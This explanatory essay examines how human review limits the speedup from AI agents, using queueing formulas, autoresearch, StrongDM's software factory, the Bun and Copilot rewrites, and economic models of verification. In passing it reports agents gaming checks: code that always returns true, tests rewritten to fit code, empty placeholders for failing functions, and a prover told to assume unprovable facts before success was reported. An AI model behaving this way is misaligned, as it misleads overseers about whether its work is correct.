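# Human review of AI output that arrives faster than people can check it

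## What human review is and what happens when output outruns it

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced and decides whether anyone should use it. It has become a practical problem because AI systems now write code, draft documents and make decisions much faster than people can check them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, measured the gap on 220 tasks. Experienced professionals estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, with web search and a tool for running code, needed about four and a half minutes. A professional then took 109 minutes to judge the quality of its work.

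GPT-5 drafted 90 times faster than the professional, but reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. Graders preferred its version to the human one only 39% of the time, and someone has to redo the work when a draft falls short. If the professional tries the model once and takes over when the draft isn't good enough, the whole job goes 1.12 times faster. If they keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough, it goes 1.39 times faster. A better model would fail less often, but review time limits the gain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a study of how researchers measure saved time, calculates that even with instant and flawless drafts the same workflow would be at most about 3.7 times faster (404 divided by 109), because a person reads every draft. The 109 minutes come from people grading for a benchmark, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to get quicker with practice, so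 this limit could rise.

GPT-5 worked here as an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a prompt for each one. People supervise agents in two main ways. A human is *in the loop* when they must approve an output or action before it takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when they watch the AI act without prior approval and can step in, as when an agent restarts crashed servers overnight and an engineer monitors the alarms. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list both as forms of oversight. *Human Agency and Oversight* describes being in the loop more loosely, as the capability to intervene in every decision, because a person who can intervene may never do so.

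One group of maintainers in the Perl programming language community follows the strict version of human review. Under the policy in *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), AI may analyse problem reports and draft changes, and a human maintainer reviews every change before it goes in. Each change is submitted as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge it into the main copy of the program once it is approved.

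Approving a pull request takes one click, but *verification* takes longer because it means establishing, by reading, testing or proof, that an output is correct and is what people wanted. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) point out in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that an approval leaves the same log entry whether the reviewer read the change carefully or only glanced at the test results.

### What review is for

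An episode from September 2026 shows much of what reviewers do. In *Astra vs. The Boys*, Arnaldi describes how a developer named Kit Langton used agents running OpenAI's Astra model to look for bugs in Effect, an open-source programming library. The agents opened 91 pull requests on the first day, 84 on the second and 31 on the third. One maintainer, Tim Smart, merged 193 of Langton's pull requests, using his own agents to investigate and revise them.

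Smart caught some errors in review. One patch would have narrowed what an existing function accepted, which could have broken programs that relied on it, so he asked for a separate function instead. In other comments, he questioned whether the work was wanted at all. A small fix for line endings came with 90 test cases, and Smart kept three. Another pull request repaired a function that duplicated another. Smart asked why the library had both, and his agents deleted the redundant one. He judged the bug findings good and the code average, and said he "had to fix up every PR".

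Automated tests help with the first of these jobs much more than the second. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, a typical test pipeline can establish that code is well formed, builds, follows the style rules and passes the existing tests. It cannot establish whether those tests are sufficient, whether the design is sound or whether the change matches what anyone intended. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests that addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code by running tests. The maintainers would not have merged many of the pull requests that passed the tests.

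Review also keeps people informed about the system they run. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes this as an unplanned side effect. Senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, so review kept pace, and the team learned how the whole system fitted together by reading each other's changes. A developer working alone has no team to inform, so this purpose doesn't apply.

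The remaining purpose is to assign responsibility. A reviewer's name on an approval shows who accepted the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using automated monitoring to direct human attention to the cases that need judgement, while leaving the verdict with a named person. This purpose differs from the others because reviewers can keep signing approvals after they have stopped reading the changes.

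### Latency and throughput

"Faster AI" can mean lower latency or higher throughput. *Latency* is the time a person waits between a request and the AI's response. *Throughput* is the amount of work finished in a given time, regardless of the wait for each item. Latency still varies a great deal. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), which compared models that write optimisation programs, found median waits ranging from 14 seconds for the fastest model to 231 seconds for the slowest.

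A faster model usually improves both latency and throughput, but they can change separately. Someone who runs twenty agents in parallel gets far more work per hour, though no single answer arrives sooner. Latency affects whoever made the request and has to wait or find something else to do, while extra throughput adds work for whoever has to approve the results. A contributor in the forum thread *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era* gives the example of adding two text functions to a shared codebase, which would take about an hour by hand or about five minutes with AI. The contributor saves about 55 minutes, but the maintainer still has a pull request to review and no reason to expect it to be shorter.

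### Generation rate and review capacity

The *generation rate*, G, is the number of items needing a decision that the AI produces in a given time. The *review capacity*, H, is the number of such items that the available people can check properly in the same time. Romanchuk and Bondar, who use the same letters, observe that G grows whenever someone runs more agents, while H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

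Trouble starts before G reaches H. Suppose that items arrive at random moments, that review times also vary at random (many short ones and a few long ones, in what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer takes the items in order. Then the average time from an item's arrival to its approval is

W = 1/(H − G)

The middle column below shows the formula's results for a capacity of ten reviews a day. The right-hand column shows the results if every review takes exactly the same time.

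| Arrivals per day (G), with H = 10 | Average time to approval, random review times | Average time to approval, identical review times |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 0.3 days |
| 9 | 1 day | 0.55 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 1.05 days |
| 12 | none: the backlog grows by 2 items a day | none: the backlog grows by 2 items a day |

Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds 19% to the work and quadruples the wait, because a reviewer can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a burst of work in the afternoon. With only enough slack for half an extra review per day, the reviewer takes a long time to clear that burst.

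The right-hand column comes from a more general formula in *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026). The formula gives the wait before a review begins as the product of three factors: congestion, G/(H − G); variability, (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean; and the average length of one review, 1/H. If review times are exponentially distributed, c is 1 and the variability factor is also 1, so adding the average length of the review itself gives 1/(H − G). If all reviews take the same time, c is 0 and the wait before a review is half as long as in the exponential case.

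Variability matters because AI can make task times more variable while lowering their average. Suppose a task takes exactly an hour by hand. With AI, nine tasks in ten need only an 18-minute check, and the tenth contains an error that the check misses and that takes five more hours to repair. The average falls from 60 minutes to 48. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, the general formula puts the wait before work starts at 30 minutes by hand and 72 minutes with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. If tasks instead arrive at 0.95 an hour, where the manual team is close to overload, the same AI cuts the wait from 9.5 hours to 5.7, because the saving in average time now outweighs the occasional long repair. A team with spare capacity and a team close to overload can therefore adopt the same tool and report opposite results.

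Once G exceeds H, no average wait exists, and at least one of three things must happen. Work can wait in a growing backlog. Reviewers can shorten each check. If they spread the time needed for ten reviews over twelve items, each item gets five-sixths of the time it needs. Or items can pass unchecked. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in the popular code repositories it covers have no recorded review, although a maintainer may well read a change without leaving a comment. Romanchuk and Bondar expect that when G exceeds H, reviewers will keep approving work they barely understand, and argue from this that nobody is then really responsible.

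*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing entry to a review queue, proves that if output grows at a compound rate while review capacity stays fixed, the backlog can stay bounded only if the share of output admitted to the queue falls towards zero at the same rate. For example, a team that can review ten items a day can check everything when output is ten items a day, half when it is twenty and a quarter when it is forty.

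A queue can also be stable and still too slow to be useful. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, compares the expected wait for approval with the time in which someone could still undo the action without compounding the harm. If the wait is longer, a formal approval step offers little control. In that situation, SARC treats the request as refused when no operator can answer in time, which keeps a human in the loop but stops the work.

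Unchecked items are the hardest of these outcomes to notice, because skipping a check makes the work look faster. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst seems to have saved 28 more minutes, but has passed on two *escaped errors*, mistakes that get through every check and end up in use. The consequences depend on who finds the errors and when.

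An organisation can act on either rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and requiring the organisation to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers when requests exceed it. Smart did something similar by hand on the third day, when he asked Langton to stop as the agents reported ever more obscure problems in the project's internal tooling. Testing capacity can also be a limit. The computers that test Effect's pull requests had hit their quota the day before, and the project got moving again only after a hosting company lent it faster ones.

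### How much faster the whole job can get

Queue formulas describe many items competing for attention. For a single piece of work from start to finish, the usual tool is *Amdahl's law*, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

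1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a software change that needs ten days, four of them for writing the code. Make writing ten times faster and the four days shrink to 0.4, the total to 6.4, and delivery is about 1.56 times faster. Make writing instant and six days remain, so the gain can never exceed 1.67. The 40% share is generous. Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code together take 25 to 35% of the software lifecycle, which would put the ceiling between 1.33 and 1.54.

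The law assumes that each stage starts after the previous one ends. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to chip design, notes that stages overlap in practice. Reviewing early parts while the agent writes later ones can shorten the total time, but faster writing saves no time if the finished draft would have had to wait for a fixed review slot anyway. The law also assumes that AI doesn't affect the other stages. An agent that helps with debugging or testing increases p and raises the ceiling on the speedup.

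How far p could grow depends on what the human share consists of. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides it into specifying the task, breaking it into pieces, verifying the output and correcting errors. Liang argues that each grows in step with the size of the task, so better agents shrink the human share without eliminating it, and acknowledges that this follows more or less directly from the model's assumptions. One assumption, that a person must inspect the output to verify it, fails where a test suite or a formal proof can do the checking. Specification is harder to remove, because checking whether an answer is correct doesn't establish which question people wanted answered.

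Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, so it may overstate how much the tools help. People who can write code ten times faster tend to start more projects, which raises G and lengthens the queue for review, which has not sped up. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes an agent that designed a specialised chip component in 80 hours, reports that human review was the team's major bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) cites a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% said the same of software delivery, though a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

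People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. Some think people should leave the workflow, because a person who must approve every step slows the system down. Others think review matters more than it used to, because models still make mistakes and someone must answer for the result. A third group wants people to check less of the output and to choose what to check by how much harm an error could do.

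## The case that faster AI takes people out of the workflow

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, argued that people had become the slowest part of AI research. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he said that to get the most from current tools, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". A system that waits for someone to prompt each step sits idle whenever that person is asleep or in a meeting. A faster model shortens the steps but not the waits between them, so the person's response time still limits the pace of the work.

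### Karpathy's overnight experiments

Karpathy's example is *autoresearch*, in which an agent runs experiments to improve the training of a small language model. The person writes a file of plain English instructions on what to explore and which constraints to respect. Data Science Dojo describes what the agent then does:

1. It reads the instructions and the whole training script, which is 630 lines long.
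2. It picks a change and edits the script.
3. It trains a model for five minutes.
4. It reads two numbers from the log, the model's score and its peak memory use.
5. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise restores the earlier version. Then it starts again.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. A lower score means the model predicts the text better. The agent may edit only the training script, not the code that computes the score, so it can't improve the score by changing how it's measured. It also can't improve the score by training for longer, because every run stops after five minutes.

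That makes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Fortune (2026) reports that in one two-day run, the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. A person starting each experiment by hand, at 12 an hour, would have needed more than seven eight-hour days without a break, and would have spent 97% of that time on experiments that produced nothing worth keeping.

An agent that tests 700 changes against one score will probably keep a few that helped by luck, or that help only in a model of that size. Karpathy therefore applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. He also let an agent work overnight on a training setup he had tuned by hand for months. According to The Decoder, it found adjustments he had overlooked, including some that interacted in ways a person could easily miss.

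Karpathy limits the argument to areas with objective measures. He doesn't expect the recent gains in coding to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to score: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse." Even in autoresearch, a person chose the goal and wrote the instructions. The agent chose what to try and could compare two numbers to decide whether to keep a change.

### StrongDM's software factory

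Most software has no single number that measures what its users want, but a three-person team at the security software company StrongDM has tried to construct one. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, the team's co-founder McCarthy (2026) sets out its rules, which forbid people to write or review code. Agents write the program from written specifications, then test and revise it until the results are good enough. Dan Shapiro, who ranks companies' use of AI in levels, calls this level the *dark factory*, after plants that can run with the lights off because nobody works inside. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, gives an example of how much depends on the specification. The team publicly released a coding agent called Attractor as three text files that describe the program in detail. Users give the files to their own coding agent, which writes the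 code.

McCarthy traces the approach to a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. With earlier models, small errors had piled up over a long task until the program collapsed. The team started in July 2025 with a ban on handwritten code and made little progress until it added tests. Then the agents began to take shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test without doing the work. An agent can also rewrite a test to match its code when both are in the same codebase.

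The team responded by testing with *scenarios*, which describe a user's task from start to finish, such as giving a new employee access to the finance spreadsheets and removing it when they leave. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents can't fit their code to them. Machine learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data to test a model on examples it hasn't seen. Willison compares this to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective.

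A language model judges how each run of a scenario went. The team calls the score *satisfaction*, meaning the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. It replaced pass or fail because much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI and can behave differently each time it runs.

An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the agents run 50 scenarios 20 times each. If 49 scenarios always work and the one that removes a former employee's access always fails, satisfaction is 98%. A person or another program has to check each scenario and identify which ones must never fail.

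The team's software manages permissions across services such as Okta, Jira, Slack and Google Drive, which limit how many requests a customer can send. To run scenarios in bulk, the team had agents build working copies of these services, which McCarthy calls a Digital Twin Universe. As Willison understood it, the agents built each copy from the service's public documentation. They aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that customers use to connect to the service.

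The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. With that many runs, the team can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, which a reviewer can't do by reading the code. If a program fails on average once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 runs is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So after 3,000 clean runs, a team can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This estimate is only reliable if the runs resemble real use and the judge recognises failures.

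### Tests that share the code's mistakes

An agent that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 calendar days, but the agent counts only working days. Its tests will count only working days too, so they will pass.

Held-out scenarios can catch this if whoever wrote them understood the request. In one scenario, a customer tries to return something after 35 calendar days and the shop should refuse. The agent's version accepts the return, so the scenario fails, and the agent can't edit the scenario to make it pass. Hidden tests find faults that visible ones miss. When researchers used a mostly automatic method to translate six programs from C into Rust, all six translations passed every test supplied with the programs, but they passed between 62% and 92% of separate tests that the system had never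 seen.

This reply works only to the extent that the scenarios are independent of the agents. McCarthy's post shows a tool for curating synthetic scenarios, which suggests that people didn't write all of them. If a model drafts a scenario from the same ambiguous specification, it may also count working days. The model that judges the runs could make the same mistake, which is a risk for any check that relies on AI.

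Repeated testing also makes the scenarios less secret. Each time the code fails a scenario, the agents learn something about what it contains, unless the factory hides the result from them. After enough rounds, they could fit the code to scenarios they have never read, just as researchers can overfit to held-out data by testing on it too often. New scenarios would help, but someone has to keep supplying them.

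Errors in the copied services can also let faulty code pass its tests. If the copy of Okta handles an unusual login differently from the real Okta, the program can pass thousands of runs and still fail for its first customer. Testing the copies with the libraries that customers use reduces this risk, because other people wrote those libraries for the real service. In November 2026, Amazon's cloud division released an official emulator of its own services, which Willison (2026) says a huge swarm of agents wrote. A provider can keep such a copy accurate more easily than its customers can.

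It is hard to tell from McCarthy's account how well this works in practice, because it includes no satisfaction scores and no count of errors that customers found. Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the team formed, and saw working demonstrations of the agents, the copied services and the simulated users. The demonstrations are good evidence that three people can build software this way, but they show little about how often the software fails.

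### When rerunning costs less than reading

The economic argument begins with the fact that an agent can produce a new draft of code for a few dollars. When people wrote all the code, throwing away a draft could waste days of someone's work, so it made sense to read it closely and repair it. McCarthy tells teams to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on *tokens*, the units of text AI companies charge for. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and a draft with its tests costs $5, $1,000 would buy either ten hours of reading or 200 drafts.

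Whether the drafts are the better purchase depends on how many wrong ones pass the tests. In this example, the prices are the same, and the tests pass every correct draft and 5% of the wrong ones. The agent keeps writing drafts until one passes. A reviewer would need an hour to read that draft and would catch any error.

| Share of drafts that are correct | Average cost until one passes | Share of passing drafts that are wrong | Reading pays if an escaped error costs more than |
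|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9.50 | 5% | $2,200 |
| 10% | $34.50 | 31% | $520 |

On the easier task, 500 of 1,000 drafts are correct, and all of those pass. Of the 500 wrong drafts, 25 also pass, so 25 of the 525 passing drafts are wrong. On the harder task, 45 of the 145 passing drafts are wrong. The last column compares the cost of reading the drafts, including replacements for those the reviewer rejects, with the expected cost of the errors that would otherwise get through.

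Retries take little time in both rows, which supports the argument. The argument is weaker for hard tasks, because each retry gives another wrong draft a chance to pass the tests. Better tests help more than further retries. If the tests passed only 0.5% of wrong drafts, the share of errors on the harder task would fall from 31% to about 4%. Supporters therefore want to move people's effort from reading code to building tests.

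Good tests also cost money. A test environment that costs $10,000 adds $10 to each change if the team makes 1,000 changes and $500 if it makes 20, so reading the changes may be cheaper on a small project. Willison has doubts about the running costs. He writes that if the method really adds $20,000 a month per engineer, the question becomes whether the products earn enough to pay for it. He gets by on a $200 monthly plan and doesn't run large numbers of simulated testers around the clock.

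### The Bun and Copilot rewrites

Companies have become willing to rewrite large programs from scratch because AI can draft code with little effort. Engineers had long regarded such rewrites as a bad bet. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls a 2000 essay in which the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's rewrite of its browser the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. Two rewrites from 2026 show what can replace line-by-line reading.

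Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic's Claude converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May, at a cost of about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

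He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote as many as 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added just over a million lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need about a working year to read it.

Several kinds of checking replaced that reading. For each piece of code, at least two other copies of Claude looked for bugs. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them caught code that released a piece of memory while another library was still using it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. The last check was Bun's existing tests, which were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked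 on the old version and the new one. The 60,624 tests on Linux contained nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

Sumner stayed in the workflow, as a human on the loop while the agents worked and in the loop for the final merge. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents and read their output. When they started replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, he changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds, rather than editing the code himself. He also compared much of the Zig and Rust code side by side.

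The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that had worked before, and the Bun team has fixed them all. In one, an agent left a temporary value in the code that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the lower limit. Another came from a line that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the fault never appeared in debug builds. Nineteen is few for a program of this size, though it counts only the faults that somebody noticed. Sumner also counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June.

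Finishing the port took 11 days, but releasing it took much longer. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) reported on 27 July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release. Over the previous 18 days, open pull requests from Bun's AI account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. Sumner had said he was confident enough to merge the rewrite but not yet to release it. The increase in open pull requests suggests that agents were proposing further changes faster than the team could deal with them.

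GitHub took more time and kept more people involved when it moved the software that runs the Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. The migration took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines. Agents wrote most of the code, for roughly $120,000 in tokens. Toub, who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović objects in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) to the headlines about a lone engineer. Teammates reviewed the work and built parts of it, but nobody read all 800,000 lines.

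InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists both automated tests and human review among the safeguards, so we can't tell from GitHub's result how well the tests would have worked alone. The team ported the program in pieces, running new Rust parts alongside the remaining TypeScript, and kept releasing new versions throughout, so users could run into a faulty piece before the team had built everything else on top of it. The team submitted the work in 128 pull requests. If those contained all the new code, they averaged about 6,250 lines each, far more than most people can read carefully in one sitting.

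In both projects, the old program already showed what the new one should do. Danjou, who moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust without being able to write Rust, gives this as his reason for trusting the result. His team kept both versions running and compared them, so the standard for correctness never came from the model. The developers of the Ladybird browser set a stricter test for a 25,000-line port. In their account, quoted by Willison (2026), the old and new code had to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and they did. A new feature has no old version to compare against, so somebody has to write down what it should do.

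Danjou still had the code reviewed, even though he could compare the port against the old program. His team split the port into changes of a few hundred lines, each short enough to review in one sitting. He says agents could have generated all the code in a few days, but the project took three weeks.

### Where the case applies

The argument for leaving people out is strongest when a computer can measure the goal and it is practical to test every draft. The companies that depend most on AI-written code run many tests. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by people. Anthropic's checks include style rules, tests, automated code and security reviews, and daily runs of programs that feed the software random input. He warns that without these checks, a team can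 end up with messy code that is hard to maintain.

The case also depends on errors being reversible and their damage being contained, because some wrong drafts will pass any set of tests. A bad idea in autoresearch wastes five minutes of computing, and the agent can restore the old script at once. Bun's users could stay on the last Zig version while volunteers tried the new one. An agent that sends payments or deletes customer records lacks these safeguards.

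StrongDM sells security software, which Willison says is the last thing he'd expect a team to build from unreviewed code. Testing against copied services keeps mistakes harmless, but a permissions error in the released product could let an intruder copy a customer's files, and restoring an earlier version of the program wouldn't undo that.

Teams can sometimes limit the cost of an error enough to skip reading the output. Suppose an error would cost $50,000 if it reached every user, far above either threshold in the table. If the team first releases the change to 1% of users and the error shows up there, the cost is closer to $500. That is low enough to justify skipping the reading on both tasks, though barely on the harder one. But this works only for errors that show up quickly and whose cost depends on how many people they reach. It may not help with a leaked password, which can do all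 its damage through one user.

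## The case that review remains the slowest step

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model around the fact that some errors take years to appear. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work independently across many kinds of task.) They argue that the cost of having machines do work keeps falling while the cost of having people check it does not, so the useful output of AI depends on how much people can check. Programmers who work with agents every day have added two arguments, one about how mistakes accumulate and one about who is responsible for them.

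### What it costs to check a task

The model ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. Having an agent do the task at position i costs

c_A(i) = i/K

where K is computing power multiplied by the knowledge the machine can draw on. Doubling K halves the cost of every task. Having a person check the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t(i)/S

where w is the checker's pay, t(i) is the time before the truth about the outcome comes out, and S is the checker's experience. Computing power doesn't appear in this formula. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a bad outcome without waiting for it.

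Catalini and colleagues multiply pay by the whole waiting time, even though no reviewer sits idle for years. They argue that whoever approves the work remains liable until the outcome is known, and that firms have to pay for this liability. This reasoning fits an investment manager better than a programmer who approves a change and moves on, so the formula probably overstates the cost of checking much everyday work.

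A firm will use an agent when the agent costs less than a person. It can afford to check the result when c_H is within B, the most it is willing to spend on checking that task. Many tasks meet the first condition and fail the second. The firm may automate them anyway, because it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the loss if something goes wrong. The *verifiable share*, s, is the fraction of the agents' work that people can afford to check. The model then defines *leakage* as

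X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work the agents do and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely they follow what people intended. Leakage is work that nobody checked and that doesn't do what people wanted, although it looks finished. One of the authors' examples is a program that passes all its functional tests but has a security hole deep in the software it depends on.

In an invented example, a firm has 100 tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest to automate. Feedback takes 0.1 hours on task 1, 0.2 hours on task 2 and so on, up to 10 hours on task 100. Reviewers earn $100 an hour, their experience S is 2, and the firm will spend up to $200 on checking a task. A check on task n then costs 5n dollars, so the firm can afford to check the first 40 tasks. At the start, agents can do the first 50 tasks. Their work is spread evenly over the tasks they can do, and τ is 0.9 throughout.

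| | At the start | Computing power doubles | Experience also falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks agents can do | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks people can afford to check | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Verifiable share | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Pieces of agent work | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Leakage | 20 | 120 | 140 |

In the middle column, output doubles and leakage grows sixfold. Leakage grows faster because the example assumes slower feedback on tasks that are harder to automate. If feedback times were unrelated to difficulty, the newly automated tasks would be as easy to check as the old ones, the verifiable share would stay at 80%, and leakage would only double, to 40. Much of the argument therefore depends on an empirical question, whether agents are moving into work with slower feedback. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products produced things people could judge in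 seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code, and that agents are now taking on longer jobs. That supports the assumption, but they don't measure feedback times.

### Losing the people who would have become reviewers

The last column of the table shows what the authors call the *missing junior loop*. People become good reviewers partly by doing routine work and seeing how it goes wrong. If agents do the routine work, fewer people get that practice. In the model, experience eventually settles at

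S = (T_m + T_sim)/d

where T_m is the time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the time they spend on deliberate practice, such as simulations, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If routine work is the only source of practice and shrinks by a quarter, experience eventually falls by a quarter too. Senior reviewers may speed this up, because their corrections become training data that helps the next agent do more of the work.

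The loss would take a long time to appear, so no data set could show it yet. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) models the same process and finds no change in the number of senior reviewers until the missing juniors would have become senior. After that, if 3.3% of senior reviewers leave each year, the first half of the eventual decline takes about another 21 years.

The evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring is mixed. Gan cites payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. In another study, junior employment fell about 9% at firms that had advertised for people to integrate AI, mostly because those firms hired more slowly. But occupations exposed to AI also tend to be ones people can do from home, and when a third study accounted for remote work, the AI effect shrank sharply and often disappeared.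 Gan's own test found no effect on young workers' employment, though it would miss people who were never hired. None of these studies measures whether people are getting worse at reviewing.

The prediction also depends on how fast pay rises with experience. In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues let experts' wages rise faster than their experience, because experts are scarce. An experienced reviewer then costs more per task despite working faster, so a fall in experience would make checking cheaper. The missing junior loop raises the cost of checking only if pay rises more slowly than experience. The formula also leaves out the quality of a check, which is the main reason to worry about losing experts.

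### Checking can get cheaper too

The best reply to the model is that better tools could make checking easier. If they halved every feedback time in the illustration, it would be practical for people to check 80 tasks instead of 40. With computing power doubled and experience intact, the verifiable share would return to 80%. Catalini and colleagues accept this and recommend tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect, simulations for training reviewers, and liability rules that give firms a reason to spend more on checking.

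How much human review limits the work depends on how much of the checking a machine can do. Suppose, in Gan's example, that a machine does 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% of the work gets checked. If the volume doubles and the number of people stays the same, that falls to 40%. If a machine can do all the checking, all the work gets checked however much arrives.

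Formal verification comes closest to this. Someone writes a specification, which is a precise mathematical description of what a program must do, and a small, trusted program checks a proof that the code meets it. In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann argues that if AI proves its own code correct, people can use that code without looking at it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes engineers reviewing a 25-line specification instead of the program.

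In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved properties of the core of xv6, a small operating system that students use. The core is 6,657 lines of code, and they found 11 bugs in the process. Agents wrote most of the detail. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, and although they didn't have to inspect it, they had to plan the work and help design the specifications. Their instructions to the agents ran to about three times the length of their paper. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the method, which works out to about 65 lines of verified code a day. Proof saved a great deal of reading, but it was still far slower than writing code.

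Agents can save people a lot of time. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify security software. He spent about six hours supervising the agent on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. From this single comparison, he estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving. For most of the software, the proofs ruled out crashes and similar faults but didn't establish that it computed the right thing. In one program for secure connections, the agent swapped two fields in the recipe for the encryption keys. Every proof passed because the specification didn't cover their order, and the error appeared when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with a standard implementation. In review, Philipp noticed that the agent had also told the proof tool to assume facts it couldn't prove, then reported success.

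People still have to check that the specification describes what they want, and Liang expects that work to remain. If a feature takes ten minutes to specify and 50 to review, removing the review lets one person handle six times as many features, but specifying twice as many features still takes twice as long. On this view, the slowest step moves from reading code to deciding what the code should do.

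Firms can also have AI check AI, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. The checker may share the agent's blind spots, so Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty in their model rather than estimating one. Researchers could measure how often the two make the same mistake. The penalty should be much smaller for a proof checker, which applies fixed rules of logic. But *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that even with formal methods, agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software.

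### Small mistakes that nobody feels

Willison (2026) thinks Mario Zechner's criticism of agents carries considerable weight because Zechner created Pi, an agent framework used by the open-source agent OpenClaw. *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Zechner, 2026) is mostly about faults too small to matter alone, such as a useless function or a duplicated piece of code. People introduce these too, but a person can write only so much in a day, so the faults build up slowly. The same person has to keep working in that code and cleans it up when it becomes unpleasant enough. A group of agents can write 20,000 lines in a few hours. If nobody reads them, nobody notices the faults until a new feature won't fit or a release deletes someone's data.

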